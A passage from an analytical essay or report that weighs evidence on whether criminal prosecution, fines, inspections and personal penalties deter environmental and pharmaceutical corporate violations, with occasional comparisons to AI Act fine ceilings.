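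Faure and Svatikova would keep prosecution for the most serious cases. They also want a judge or prosecutor to check the agencies' decisions, because officials can grow too close to the firms they regulate.

### Prosecutions and warnings in Israel

*The relative advantages of criminal versus administrative environmental enforcement actions in Israel* (Tal, Aharon and Yuhas-Peled, 2010) examines whether polluters had stopped polluting. The researchers drew a random sample of criminal cases that had ended in a court ruling between 2000 and 2005, and matched each with an administrative case involving a similar violation and polluter. They had 80 pairs after discarding unsuitable cases. In 2008, several years after most of the violations, they visited every site and graded whether the problem had gone completely, partly or not at all.

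The violation had completely disappeared at 76 per cent of the prosecuted sites, compared with 51 per cent of the others. Chance would very rarely produce so large a gap in samples of this size. Prosecuted sites did better in every field the team examined.

| Type of violation | Completely removed after prosecution | Completely removed after administrative action |
|---|---|---|
| Water pollution | 82% | 59% |
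| Air pollution | 60% | 24% |
| Hazardous materials | 72% | 55% |

Prosecution was slower, with only 27 per cent of criminal cases ending within two years, compared with 46 per cent of administrative ones. Investigators took about four months on average, lawyers took another year to write an indictment, usually under three pages long, and the courts took 2.1 years. Polluters often kept polluting in the meantime. However, more administrative cases than criminal ones lasted five years or longer, apparently because regional officials were reluctant to hand them over to criminal investigators.

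Israeli courts did not imprison polluters, fines were usually low, and the environment ministry collected only about half of them. Tal and colleagues attribute the better results to fear of sanctions and the stigma of a conviction. If they are right, the criminal process had an effect well beyond that of the fines, as supporters of corporate criminal liability claim.

But the administrative cases in this study did not involve fines. Officials sent warning letters and held hearings, and little happened to polluters that ignored them. The study compares a weak punishment with no punishment, so it can't show whether a conviction works better than a fine of the same size. Israel had passed a clean air law that would let the ministry impose fines from 2011, and Tal and colleagues expected it to make administrative enforcement dramatically more effective.

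The matching is another weakness, because officials may have prosecuted the cases with the clearest evidence or the simplest remedy, which would make prosecution look more effective than it was. Many of the air pollution prosecutions concerned farmers burning rubbish, which is easier to stop than emissions from a chemical plant. The team also counted a factory that had gone out of business as a complete success, and an officer of the ministry's criminal enforcement unit accompanied them to the sites. They studied only polluters that the state had already caught, so their results concern specific deterrence and don't measure the effect on other firms.

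Evidence from Israeli dairies suggests that financial help matters as well as the threat of punishment. Under a reform that began in 1999, the government paid half the cost of new drainage and waste treatment. By 2008, every dairy in the sample that had been prosecuted was free of pollution, compared with 58 per cent of those that had faced only administrative action.

### Standing trial in Germany

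In *Environmental Crime and Punishment*, Almer and Goeschl (2010) studied environmental crime under the German Penal Code and concluded that criminal sanctions deter potential offenders. The prospect of standing trial was one of the strongest deterrents, and mattered more than the chance of conviction or the size of the fine.

*The Economics of Environmental Crime*, Almer's 2009 doctoral thesis, describes an earlier version of the analysis in detail. That version covers 15 of the 16 German states from 1995 to 2005. For each state and year, Almer calculated the number of reported environmental crimes per inhabitant and the share of suspects whom prosecutors brought to trial, among other measures of enforcement. He then estimated how reported crime changed with enforcement, allowing for lasting differences between states, nationwide changes from year to year and each state's crime rate in the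 previous year.

A one-percentage-point rise in the share of suspects who stood trial was associated with about 1 per cent less reported crime, and a similar rise in the share of convicted offenders who went to prison was associated with about 1.5 per cent less. The chance of conviction and the chance of a heavy fine had no reliable effect. Since a court appearance requires little time or travel, Almer suspects that people fear the damage to their reputation.

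Almer and Goeschl's *The Sopranos redux* found clear evidence of general deterrence of illegal waste disposal in 44 counties of Baden-Württemberg. In the thesis, which also covers that state's counties, the prospect of trial again deterred people, but the prospect of prison did not.

These results are limited evidence on whether to convict companies, because everyone tried was an individual. The data do not show whether the offenders acted for a business. Most environmental crime in the period was illegal waste disposal, which could range from dumping by a chemical firm to one person discarding an old refrigerator. Almer writes that his results do not prove criminal sanctions superior to regulatory ones, which he did not measure.

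The timing is also hard to explain as deterrence. Potential offenders would probably need time to notice that prosecutors had become stricter, but when Almer used the previous year's enforcement figures instead of the same year's, the effect of standing trial shrank to a fraction and he could no longer distinguish it from zero. The same-year link might instead reflect changes in reporting. If the police receive many reports of trivial dumping, the number of suspects rises and the share who go to trial falls, even if no one fears the courts less. Almer tested for such reverse effects and found little sign of them, but his sample was small.

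Almer's conclusion about police work is harder to accept because it conflicts with his own coefficients. The clearance rate is the share of reported crimes for which the police identify a suspect, and he calculates that when it rises by 1 per cent, reported crime falls by about 0.8 per cent. His coefficients imply that reported crime falls as the clearance rate rises to about 52 per cent and increases beyond that point, and the average rate in his data was 59 per cent.

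Almer suggests that if publicity is what deters people, regulators could add a public element to their own procedures without the expense of a prosecution. In Germany, by contrast, a company that accepts a corporate fine avoids a public hearing.

### What a violation costs the company

The best-known study of reputation and pollution concerns companies rather than individuals. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), by Jonathan Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly, compared the fall in market value of publicly traded American companies that had broken environmental law with what each had to pay in fines, damages and clean-up costs.

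The companies lost a significant amount of value, but the loss was about as large as the legal penalties, so investors seem to have expected little further damage from angry customers. This may be because, as Khanna points out, customers have less reason to avoid a firm that polluted somebody else's river. Almer cites the study as support for the importance of reputational losses, but it found that legal penalties accounted for most of the loss.

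For the budget example, this finding favours administrative fines. Prosecuting alone was the better policy only if a conviction cost the company €30,000 on top of its €15,000 fine, and the American evidence suggests that the extra loss is normally small. This evidence is not conclusive, because the study did not compare the same violation under a criminal and an administrative label. Share prices also reflect investors' losses, not a chief executive's embarrassment at having to appear in court.

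The German and American results are compatible if the threat of a trial deters people more than it deters companies. That would strengthen the case for prosecuting executives, which Germany can already do, more than the case for convicting their employer.

### What the EU has required

The EU favoured criminal law in 2008, when its first environmental crime directive required member states to make serious violations criminal offences. The preamble claimed that criminal penalties show a "social disapproval of a qualitatively different nature" from administrative ones. Faure, in *The Development of Environmental Criminal Law in the EU and its Member States*, objected that the directive did not mention administrative penalties, just as Britain and Belgium were adding them. He feared the legislation would be symbolic, because prosecutors could still dismiss cases and judges could still impose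 small fines.

According to Petzsche and Bohn, the European Commission's October 2020 evaluation of the directive found considerable enforcement failures in every member state. This supports Faure's fear that a criminal label achieves little if nobody uses it. But the evaluation cannot show that administrative fines would have worked better, because the failures also occurred in countries that had them. It also cannot show how much pollution there would have been without the directive.

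A new directive in 2024 added offences and prescribed longer maximum prison sentences for individuals, but member states may still punish companies with either criminal or non-criminal fines. This choice accommodates countries such as Germany and does not reflect a finding that the two kinds of fine deter equally. The directive sets the same floor for the maximum fine under either label, and Germany plans to comply by raising the maximum amounts of its corporate fine.

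Much of the rest of the directive is about enforcement. Member states must give investigators of serious environmental crime the tools they use against organised crime, such as telephone tapping. They must also train and equip the responsible authorities, and adopt a national strategy by May 2027. If enforcement then improves, it will be difficult to tell whether the new offences or the extra resources caused the improvement.

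### Whether Germany enforces its law

German scholars disagree about whether the Commission's criticism applies to Germany. Hans-Jörg Albrecht, Michael Heghmanns, Michael Kubiciel and Michael Pfohl have disputed that the country has an enforcement deficit. Petzsche and Bohn reply that estimates put environmental crime worldwide at $110 billion to $281 billion in 2018, making it the third-largest field of crime. They say they cannot explain why Germany should have so little of it.

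That is a weak argument by itself. The worldwide total includes illegal logging, mining and fishing, much of which happens in countries with tropical forests or poorly guarded coasts. A low number of German cases could mean German companies mostly obey the law.

Defenders of German enforcement can point to the official clearance rate for environmental crime, which Ecornet's *Development and status of environmental crime in Germany* puts at between 57 and 62 per cent in each year from 2010 to 2021, slightly higher than for crime in general. But the rate covers only reported crimes, and Ecornet notes that there are probably many others. The mix of cases also matters, since 38 per cent of the environmental offences known to the authorities in 2020 fell under the Animal Protection Act and only 12 per cent were water pollution.

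Almer's thesis supports Petzsche and Bohn better than the worldwide estimates do. States reported about 2 per cent more environmental crime for each additional percentage point of people who strongly supported the Green Party, and roughly 9 per cent less when the conservative parties were in government. These differences probably reflect how hard citizens and officials look for offences, since Green support is unlikely to increase actual crime and conservative government is unlikely to reduce it. Kubiciel's survey of prosecution offices also suggests that enforcement effort matters, as many had not investigated a company for years. However, the survey concerned corporate fines for all kinds of offences.

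Neither side can prove its case from the number of recorded crimes, because a country that ignores pollution and a country that prevents it would both record few offences. Inspecting a random sample of factories would show which description fits Germany better.

### A comparison that would settle the question

To find out whether the label itself deters companies, a government would have to keep everything else the same. It could choose moderately serious violations that either a prosecutor or an agency could handle, and randomly assign some districts to criminal proceedings and the rest to administrative ones. Both groups would have equally frequent inspections and equally large fines. Inspectors would visit a random sample of companies before the change and again several years later. Assigning whole districts would capture the effect on companies that had only seen their neighbours fined.

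The experiment should also vary publicity. In half of the cases in each group, the authorities would name the company and hold a public hearing. They would close the other half as quietly as the law allowed. If publicity deterred companies under both labels, Almer would be right that regulators can obtain much of the benefit without a prosecution. If only convictions deterred them, supporters of corporate criminal liability would have evidence that they now lack.

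No government is likely to run such an experiment, partly because companies would object to being treated differently based on their location. The reforms in Flanders and England are the closest thing to a natural experiment. Flanders let its regional agency impose fines from 2009 when the prosecutor declined to act, and England gave its Environment Agency similar powers in 2010. Researchers could compare English companies before and after the change with Scottish ones, whose regulator gained comparable powers only later.

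Researchers would still need to know how many companies broke the law in each place, not just how many the authorities caught. The 2024 directive requires member states to report statistics on investigations and convictions. Researchers would also need the number of sites, inspectors and inspections. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU asked for these figures in a 2001 recommendation, but Faure found hardly any sign that governments had supplied them.

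## Does the chance of being caught matter more than the size of the penalty?

American water law provides much of the information that European researchers lack. Large factories that discharge into rivers must measure their waste water and report the results every month, so researchers can count violations even where no inspector was present. They can then study whether firms respond more to a larger penalty or to a higher chance of receiving one. Under the condition p × F > b, the two have the same effect, because doubling the chance of a penalty raises the expected penalty as much as doubling its size.

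### Fines on paper mills

*Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) covers 217 large American pulp, paper and paperboard mills from 1988 to 1996. It tracks two common pollutants, solid particles and organic matter that uses up a river's oxygen as it rots. Almost half the mills broke a limit at least once. Mills committed 423 violations and the authorities imposed 24 civil fines averaging $48,000, so the expected fine was about $2,700 per violation. Fifteen of the 23 authorities imposed no fines for these pollutants.

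Shimshack and Ward estimated how likely a mill was to break its limit in a given month, depending on whether the authority had fined that mill, or any mill in the same state, during the previous year. They controlled for inspections, the mill's size and past discharges, the season, and lasting differences between states.

In the year after a single fine, the probability of a violation fell by about 64 per cent across the whole state. It fell only slightly more at the fined mill, by 67 per cent, and the difference could be due to chance. In the second year the statewide reduction was only about 27 per cent, which could also be due to chance. Formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect, and an extra inspection had a small effect that soon faded.

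This is strong evidence of general deterrence, and it suggests that managers care whether their own regulator fines anybody. Authorities impose fines and send formal notices after bad spells, but violations fell only after the fines. This makes it less likely that they fell simply because a bad spell had ended.

However, the result is based on only 24 fines. Kang and Silveira note that the data used in this and other early studies don't show which violation a sanction was for, so Shimshack and Ward had to assume that a fine for excess discharges was for a violation in the year before the fine.

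If the result holds in other fields, it suggests that deterrence is weak in parts of Germany, where many of the prosecution offices in Kubiciel's survey had not investigated a company for years. A company in one of those districts would learn from its neighbours' experience that companies there are rarely investigated.

The size of the fine seemed to matter much less. A 1 per cent increase in fines reduced violations by 0.11 per cent, so doubling fines would have cut violations by about 7 per cent. However, Shimshack and Ward used each state's total recent fines, which were zero in many years. The estimate therefore partly reflects whether there was a fine at all, so it can't be used to predict what would happen if every fine were ten times larger.

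Later reviews support the broad finding. In *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement*, Gray and Shimshack (2011) concluded that enforcement substantially reduces violations at both the targeted firm and others, and also reduces emissions. In *Monitoring, Enforcement, & Environmental Compliance*, a 2007 review for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), Shimshack was less sure that the effect on other firms fades with time and that its reach is limited. In *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance*, Shimshack and Alm (2019) added that deterrence can't explain everything firms do about pollution.

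A fine in one state can also increase pollution in another. Mary Evans and colleagues found in a 2018 study, described by the Darden School of Business, that after enforcement in one state, plants in the same industry elsewhere polluted more. Companies may move production to places where regulators are more relaxed.

### Chance and size tested separately

Earnhart and Friesen (2014), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, were the first to directly compare the effects of the chance of punishment and its size in environmental law. Earlier research on ordinary crime had mostly found that the chance matters more, while laboratory experiments had found the opposite. Earnhart and Friesen studied 508 large American chemical plants from 1995 to 2001. They measured the chance of punishment by the number of federal sanctions in the previous year, and its size by the average cost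 of each sanction. Then they looked at how much of its permitted discharge each plant used.

Where sanctions were both frequent and large, increasing either one reduced pollution, and frequency had the stronger effect. Where both were very low, increasing either tended to go with more pollution. Increasing the number of sanctions on other plants raised pollution in about 70 per cent of the monthly observations, whereas increasing their size reduced it in 31 per cent and never significantly raised it. Making very small fines larger was therefore safer than imposing them more often.

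Their explanation is that managers obey partly because they think it is right. A small penalty can weaken that motive without giving them a strong enough financial reason to replace it. Plant managers may also have concluded, after seeing a regulator punish someone else, that the risk of being punished themselves had passed.

The warning is weaker than the percentages make it look. The average plant could expect a federal sanction roughly once in 40 years, so the estimates for frequent sanctions depend on very few cases. The average plant also discharged only about a third of what its permit allowed, which means much of the extra pollution was legal. Earnhart and Friesen left out state sanctions, which made up 22 of the 24 fines in Shimshack and Ward's paper-mill study. That may be why they found that sanctions against neighbouring plants had a harmful effect, while Shimshack and Ward found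 a very beneficial one.

California's experience fits the idea that a penalty must be large as well as likely to deter violations. The state introduced mandatory minimum penalties of $3,000 for certain water violations. Violations that were cheap to avoid, such as late reports, became less common, but the penalty was often far below the cost of keeping pollutants within the limits.

Private firms may be harder to influence than public ones. The University of Kansas's *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ* summarises research by Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson on 728 privately owned and 1,787 government-owned facilities in six states between 1997 and 2016. Enforcement against a government-owned facility reduced its later violations, but enforcement against a private one had no significant effect. These results concern how a sanction affects the facility that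 receives it, where the paper-mill results were also weak. The sanctions may have been too small to matter to private owners.

### Inspections chosen by lot

Regulators usually inspect the firms they suspect, which makes it hard to tell whether inspections change behaviour. Telle (2012), in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, avoided this problem by helping the Norwegian environmental agency choose firms at random. The study covered about 2,000 firms that imported manufactured goods from Asia that might contain hazardous substances. The agency had barely enforced the rules before 2007. It then sent some firms a letter announcing many more audits, and carried out 534 audits over the next few years. In some audits an official visited the firm and filled in a form, and in the rest the firm filled in the same form itself.

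The letter had no detectable effect. Officials later found violations at 41 per cent of the firms that received it and 33 per cent of those that did not, a difference that chance could explain. Audits worked much better, and a visit had more effect than a form. Among firms audited the year before, 26 per cent were in violation, compared with 41 per cent of the others.

Telle attributes this to the agency's practice of normally warning first and punishing only firms that ignore the warning. A firm that expects a second chance loses nothing by waiting for the inspector. F is close to zero the first time a firm is caught, so raising p changes little. Telle can't rule out that some firms didn't read or didn't believe the letter, but the explanation fits both results. It also implies that a system that warns first can't deter a violation that does its damage before anybody finds it.

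The self-audit forms also appear to have left out violations. Officials found violations at 54 per cent of the firms they visited, but only 30 per cent of the firms that audited themselves reported any. The agency had assigned the type of audit at random, so the true rates should have been about the same. Telle does not claim that firms lied about all the missing violations, as some may not have understood the rules.

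For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with an environmental regulator in India to double the rate of inspections at a randomly chosen group of plants. Compliance rose only slightly. The extra inspections were assigned at random and found fewer extreme violators than the visits officials chose themselves. Officials normally inspected half the plants less than once a year, but might inspect those they expected to be dirtiest ten times. The paper's 2014 version estimated that a random inspection imposed about half the cost on a plant that an ordinary one did.

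Duflo and her colleagues estimated that the inspections officials chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have. This estimate comes from a model fitted to the experiment, so it is less certain than the finding that extra inspections had a small effect. They also found that the regulator had poor information about which plants were polluting, so better measurement would have raised the chance of catching the worst offenders without more inspections.

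More inspections do not always reduce pollution, because a factory can correct its paperwork and still emit as much as before. Telle's *Effects of inspections on plants' regulatory and environmental performance* linked a higher chance of inspection to fewer violations at Norwegian factories, but the benefit to the environment was doubtful.

### The Harrington paradox

In an average month, nearly 98 per cent of the paper mills kept within their limits, even though only about one violation in 18 led to a fine. Economists call this the Harrington paradox, after a 1988 article by Winston Harrington. *A dissolving paradox* (Nyborg and Telle, 2004) describes it as the combination of regulators seldom inspecting, rarely punishing the violations they find, and firms nevertheless seeming to comply most of the time.

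Harrington answered that a regulator can treat firms differently according to their record. Suppose it costs a plant €10,000 a year to comply, and the law caps the fine at €8,000. Even if an inspector came every year, the plant would rather pay the fine than comply. Now suppose the regulator divides plants into a trusted group and a distrusted group. It inspects trusted plants one year in five and moves violators to the distrusted group without fining them. It inspects distrusted plants every year, fines violators €8,000 and returns compliant plants to the trusted group.

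A plant that always breaks the rules pays €8,000 a year. It does better to spend €10,000 on complying for one year, because that earns it an average of five years in the trusted group, where it can pollute without being fined. Its average cost is then about €1,700 a year. The threat of stricter treatment gets the plant to comply one year in six, without the regulator ever collecting a fine, which a larger number of ordinary inspections could not do.

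The argument depends on assumptions that real regulators can't count on. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) showed that it may fail when firms differ and the regulator doesn't know their compliance costs. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) tested it in a laboratory. Participants moved between two groups with different chances of inspection and different fines, but their behaviour changed less sharply than Harrington's model predicts.

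The US Environmental Protection Agency imposes high fines on repeat air polluters and can label them high-priority violators, which is itself a burden to most plants. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates that without this escalation, pollution damage would be 164 per cent higher if total fines stayed the same. Keeping damage at its present level would require raising fines by 519 per cent. These are simulations, but they suggest that a regulator that keeps track of offenders can limit pollution with much smaller fines.

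Heyes and Rickman (1999), in *Regulatory dealing*, offered another explanation, in which an agency overlooks some violations in return for better compliance elsewhere. A company with several plants might clean up the worst one because the agency is lenient about the rest.

Nyborg and Telle doubted that there was a paradox to explain. Norwegian officials found violations in 79 per cent of their inspections from 1997 to 2002, and considered prosecution in only about 3 per cent from 1992 to 2002. But most violations were minor, such as an incomplete internal audit, and firms could correct them after a warning. Serious violations seldom lasted. Only one firm faced a recommendation for prosecution after two inspections in a row, and virtually every firm that the agency formally accused received a criminal penalty. Firms broke rules when they had little to lose and obeyed when they faced a credible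 threat, much as Becker's theory predicts.

This does not fully account for the American mills, which mostly kept to their actual discharge limits. They probably had little to gain from a violation. Once a mill has paid for its treatment plant, running it properly is fairly cheap, and many firms stay some way below the limit to avoid breaching it by accident. The mills also had to report their own violations, and any employee who falsified a report risked prison. They were therefore very likely to be caught, and the main uncertainty was whether the regulator would act.

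### Billion-dollar settlements with drug companies

The American pharmaceutical industry has faced far larger penalties, with much less obvious success. In most of the big cases, companies overcharged public health programmes, paid doctors to prescribe their products, or promoted medicines for uses that the Food and Drug Administration had not approved. Doctors may prescribe a medicine for an unapproved use, but the company may not market it for that use.

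In *Financial Penalties Imposed on Large Pharmaceutical Firms for Illegal Activities* (JAMA, 2020), Denis Arnold, Oliver Stewart and Tammy Beck examined the penalties paid by 26 of the largest drug companies from 2003 to 2016. Twenty-two of them paid a total of $33 billion, and eleven companies accounted for 88 per cent of this. GlaxoSmithKline paid the most, almost $10 billion, but that was less than 2 per cent of its revenue over the period, and most companies paid less than 1 per cent.

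*Twenty-Seven Years of Pharmaceutical Industry Criminal and Civil Penalties* (2018), by the American consumer group Public Citizen, lists 412 settlements with federal and state governments from 1991 to 2017, totaling $38.6 billion. Thirty-one companies settled with the federal government more than once, led by Pfizer with 11 settlements and Merck with 10.

The biggest settlements look more serious when measured against one year's sales. The table compares five of them with the company's worldwide sales in the previous year.

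| Company and year | Main medicines | Settlement | Share of the previous year's sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eli Lilly, 2009 | Zyprexa | $1.4 billion | about 7% |
| Pfizer, 2009 | Bextra and others | $2.3 billion | about 5% |
| Abbott, 2012 | Depakote | $1.5 billion | about 4% |
| GSK, 2012 | Paxil, Wellbutrin, Avandia | $3 billion | about 7% |
| Johnson & Johnson, 2013 | Risperdal and others | $2.2 billion | about 3% |

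All five settlements are at or above 3 per cent of turnover, the AI Act's ceiling for large developers. But each covered several years of illegal conduct, so the cost per year was much lower.

The government often adds a corporate integrity agreement to the payment. The agreement normally lasts five years and requires the company to appoint a compliance officer, train its staff, pay an independent organisation to check its sales practices, and report every year to the health department's inspector general. In return, the inspector general agrees not to exclude the company from federal health programmes. A company that breaks the agreement can face daily fines and, eventually, exclusion.

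These agreements should make further violations easier to detect, but Pfizer's history is discouraging. Pfizer signed one in 2002, after a case about the price of its cholesterol drug Lipitor, and another in 2004, after its subsidiary Warner-Lambert pleaded guilty to illegally marketing the epilepsy drug Neurontin. Sales staff promoted the painkiller Bextra for unapproved uses from 2002 until the company withdrew it in 2005. Michael Loucks, the acting US attorney in Boston, pointed out that Pfizer was breaking the same laws elsewhere in its business while settling the Neurontin case. The 2009 settlement included a third agreement.

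Pfizer's record shows that monitors may miss a large sales campaign. One company's record can't show that integrity agreements are useless, though, since Pfizer might have behaved worse without them. GSK's 2012 agreement went further by requiring the company to be able to take back executives' bonuses, which addresses the problem that the people who make the decisions aren't the ones who pay for them.

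### The European fine that never came

Since 2007, the European Commission has been able to fine a company that holds an EU marketing authorisation, the licence to sell a medicine throughout the Union. The maximum fine is 5 per cent of the company's yearly EU turnover, which would be €400 million for a company with EU sales of €8 billion. The Commission can also impose daily payments until a violation ends. The European Medicines Agency investigates, and the Commission decides. The offences are mostly breaches of duties attached to the licence, such as failing to report side effects. Illegal promotion, which dominates the American cases, is largely a matter for national authorities.

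The Swiss company Roche was the first to face this procedure. In 2012 British inspectors discovered that it had not properly assessed about 80,000 reports from an American patient support programme, including about 15,000 that concerned deaths. Nobody knew whether the medicines had caused any of the deaths, since many of the patients were already gravely ill, but companies have a duty to assess such reports in order to find out.

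The agency opened its investigation in October 2012. A year later its scientists concluded that the failure did not change their view of the medicines' benefits and risks. The Commission closed the case at the end of 2017 without a fine. This may have been fair to Roche, but it showed other companies that a serious failure in safety reporting could lead to five years of correspondence and no penalty. A ceiling of 5 per cent does little to deter companies that expect the Commission never to fine them, and the same is true of the ceiling on its fines under the AI Act.

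### Why the two records differ

One reason fines seem to work on paper mills and fail on drug companies is that a mill's excess discharge is measured and appears in a monthly report. Illegal promotion happens in conversations between sales staff and doctors, and prosecutors usually learn of it when an employee comes forward. The False Claims Act, the American law against defrauding the government, encourages employees to do so by letting a whistleblower sue on the government's behalf and keep between 15 and 30 per cent of the money recovered. But a case can take many years, and if no employee comes forward, the government may never learn of the violation.

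Better measurement can help even without higher fines. *Evidence of How Electronic Reporting and Automated Auditing Affects Regulatory Compliance*, an EPA working paper, examines a programme that checked water-pollution reports automatically. Reports became more complete and discharges fell, while reported violations rose. Inspectors also seemed to focus more on plants with recent violations. A rise in recorded violations can therefore be a sign that enforcement is improving, which is one reason to interpret counts of settlements carefully.

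The settlement figures also have no comparison group. Shimshack and Ward could compare mills in a state that had just imposed a fine with the same mills at other times. The drug studies record only the misconduct that the authorities caught. Four of the 26 companies in the JAMA study paid nothing, but they may have been honest, lucky or in a part of the business that prosecutors were not examining.

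A company that settles repeatedly has not always reoffended after being penalised. GSK's 2012 case concerned conduct that began in the late 1990s, so some of it happened before the company paid its earlier penalties. Pfizer is a clearer example of reoffending, because its staff kept promoting Bextra after the company had promised to reform.

A fall in settlements is just as ambiguous. Public Citizen reported that federal criminal penalties dropped from $2.7 billion in 2012 and 2013 to $317 million in 2016 and 2017. Companies may have been deterred, but prosecutors also had reason to bring fewer cases over the promotion of medicines for unapproved uses. In December 2012 a federal appeals court had overturned the conviction of a sales representative, Alfred Caronia, for such promotion, because the Constitution protected his speech.

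Research with a proper comparison looks more favourable to enforcement. The economist Jetson Leder-Luis used millions of medical claims to study how billing changed after whistleblower cases about fraud against Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. He estimated that settlements worth $1.9 billion saved Medicare nearly $19 billion by deterring further fraud. His cases were mostly about overbilling by those who treat patients, so they don't settle whether enforcement deters illegal drug marketing. Researchers could study that with a similar method, comparing how prescriptions for unapproved uses changed after a settlement with how they changed for rival medicines.

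The size of the gain is probably the most important difference. A mill that let its treatment plant deteriorate saved a modest amount, and a $48,000 fine could outweigh that if managers expected one. GSK sold about $28 billion of the three main medicines in its case during the years the government investigated. If illegal conduct brought in even a tenth of those sales, and most of that was profit, the gain was nearly as large as the $3 billion settlement.

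The settlement also came about ten years after much of the conduct. At a discount rate of 8 per cent, $3 billion paid after ten years is worth about $1.4 billion at the start. Under these assumptions, GSK would have profited even if it had been certain to be caught. Quicker cases and larger penalties would have solved that problem, but better detection would not.

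## Are personal penalties and licence withdrawals used, and do they work?

A company can treat a $3 billion settlement as a business cost, but not a manager's prison sentence, and losing its licence to operate could put it out of business. But even the harshest penalty deters people only if they think the authorities might use it.

### Prison for polluters

*How real is the threat of imprisonment for environmental crime?* (Billiet and Rousseau, 2011) examines judgments by seven Flemish criminal courts and the appeal court in Ghent from 2003 to 2007. The courts tried 1,882 defendants, four-fifths of them individuals, and convicted about three in four. The lower courts gave a prison sentence to 10 per cent of the individuals they convicted, nearly always with a fine. The average prison sentence was 4.4 months.

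Very few of these people went to jail. Judges fully suspended two-thirds of the sentences, so the offender would serve time only if he got into trouble again. The justice ministry also had a policy of not enforcing short sentences. Until January 2005 it made an exception for environmental crime, and an environmental offender with less than four months to serve usually spent about 15 days in jail. After that, nobody served a sentence of six months or less. Of the 1,023 individuals the lower courts convicted, only about five received an unsuspended sentence of more than six months.

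Most violations never reached a judge. *Judicial Policy Lines in the Criminal Sanctioning of Environmental Offenses* (Billiet, Blondiau and Rousseau, 2011) reports that about 8 per cent of Flemish environmental cases end in a criminal court and that prosecutors dismiss about 60 per cent. Together, these figures imply that about six recorded violations in a thousand led to a prison sentence. Under the 2005 rules, about three in ten thousand would have led to any time in jail. The estimate is rough because the two sets of figures cover different courts and years.

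Judges kept prison for the worse cases. Offences that harmed people's health made up 8 per cent of all offences prosecuted but 26 per cent of those punished with prison. Offenders who had tried to limit the damage were less likely to be sent to prison. Half of the people sentenced to prison in the lower courts had committed their offences in their private lives, so the threat of prison for managers was even smaller.

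Other countries differ widely, as the figures that Billiet and Rousseau collected show.

| Place and period | Offenders who received a prison sentence | Length or execution |
|---|---|---|
| Flanders, 2003–2007 | 10% of individuals convicted in the lower courts | Two-thirds fully suspended |
| United States, federal courts, 1996–2002 | 36% of environmental defendants sentenced | Nearly 60% for a year or less |
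| United Kingdom, 2002 | 0.6% of environmental offenders sentenced | Average of 15.5 months for six people jailed in 2007 |
| Netherlands, 2008 | About 3% of environmental offenders sentenced | No figure |

The American share is high partly because federal prosecutors bring criminal charges only in serious cases, while European courts also see many minor first offences. American judges still imprisoned polluters less often than federal defendants overall, more than 80 per cent of whom received a prison sentence in the same period. One likely reason is that polluters rarely had a criminal record.

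Billiet and Rousseau had no figures on how many Flemish firms obeyed the law, so they could not test whether the threat of prison worked. They were concerned because the authorities' other measures depend on that threat. Under Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's theory of the "enforcement pyramid", regulators start with advice and warnings and move to harsher measures only against those who don't respond. The milder measures work because offenders expect worse to follow. If the authorities never carry out the harshest sanction, offenders may stop taking the warnings seriously. The Belgian media had reported widely that people were not serving their prison sentences, so polluters probably knew.

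Still, a manager may fear the disgrace of a prison sentence even if he never goes to prison. Almer found that the prospect of a trial deterred environmental crime in Germany, which gives this some support.

### The Purdue executives

The best-known American case against drug executives concerned OxyContin, an opioid painkiller. Sales staff had told doctors that it was less addictive and less likely to be abused than other painkillers. In May 2007 the Purdue Frederick Company, an affiliate of Purdue Pharma, pleaded guilty to a felony and agreed to pay about $600 million, roughly a fifth of its revenue from the drug during the years of the fraud.

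Three of its senior officers, Michael Friedman, Paul Goldenheim and Howard Udell, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour under the responsible corporate officer doctrine. They admitted that they had the power to prevent or correct the fraud, but prosecutors did not accuse them of knowing about it. Each received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $5,000 fine. Together they gave up about $34.5 million in pay.

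A few months later the US health department's inspector general decided to exclude them from federal health programmes for 20 years. The government will not pay for anything an excluded person supplies, so hardly any drug company could employ them. The inspector general cut the period to 15 years because they had helped the authorities to combat abuse of OxyContin. In January 2009 the inspector general's office (HHS-OIG) announced that an administrative judge had upheld the 15-year exclusion. An appeals board then reduced it to 12 years because the board found no substantial evidence that the false marketing had harmed patients.

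The men challenged their exclusion in court. In the leading ruling, *Friedman v. Sebelius* (2012), the federal appeal court in Washington held that the government could exclude the executives because their convictions related to a fraud, even though nobody had shown that they took part in it. The judges did not regard exclusion as a criminal punishment, and thought the government was entitled to stop dealing with officers who had failed to prevent a fraud against it. But they sent the case back because the health department had not explained why it chose 12 years. All the earlier exclusions it cited as comparable involved a felony or a prison sentence, and the law's starting point for a misdemeanour was three years.

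The ruling's reasoning is useful to a country that requires personal guilt for punishment. German authorities can already ban an unreliable trader who is not at fault, and a ban on AI executives with a bad safety record could be justified in the same way, as a precaution rather than a punishment.

The case does not seem to have reformed Purdue. In November 2020, Purdue Pharma pleaded guilty to federal felonies for conduct that prosecutors dated from 2007, the year of the first plea, to 2017. They charged no executives this time. The three convicted men had left, so the later conduct doesn't show how punishment affects the people punished, but it does suggest that the owners and managers who stayed learned little from their colleagues' convictions.

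### How rarely prosecutors use the doctrine

*Executives Should Think Twice Before Accepting Pleas 'Relating to Fraud'* (Gitterman, 2013) reports that prosecutors seldom used the rule under which John Park was convicted in the decades after the Supreme Court upheld his conviction. When they did, the defendant had typically known about the violation or taken part in it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) preferred to work on felonies. The inspector general can separately exclude the managers of a convicted company without charging them, but did so only about 30 times between 1996 and 2013, mostly against people who ran small businesses.

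Both agencies said in 2010 that they would pursue executives more often. The inspector general had concluded that billion-dollar settlements were not changing drug companies' behaviour. The table shows the main cases that followed, as they stood in 2013.

| Executive and company | Outcome in court | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Marc Hermelin, KV Pharmaceutical | 30 days in jail and $1.9 million in fines and forfeitures | Excluded in 2010, before his conviction |
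| Howard Solomon, Forest | No charge | The inspector general proposed it, then dropped it |
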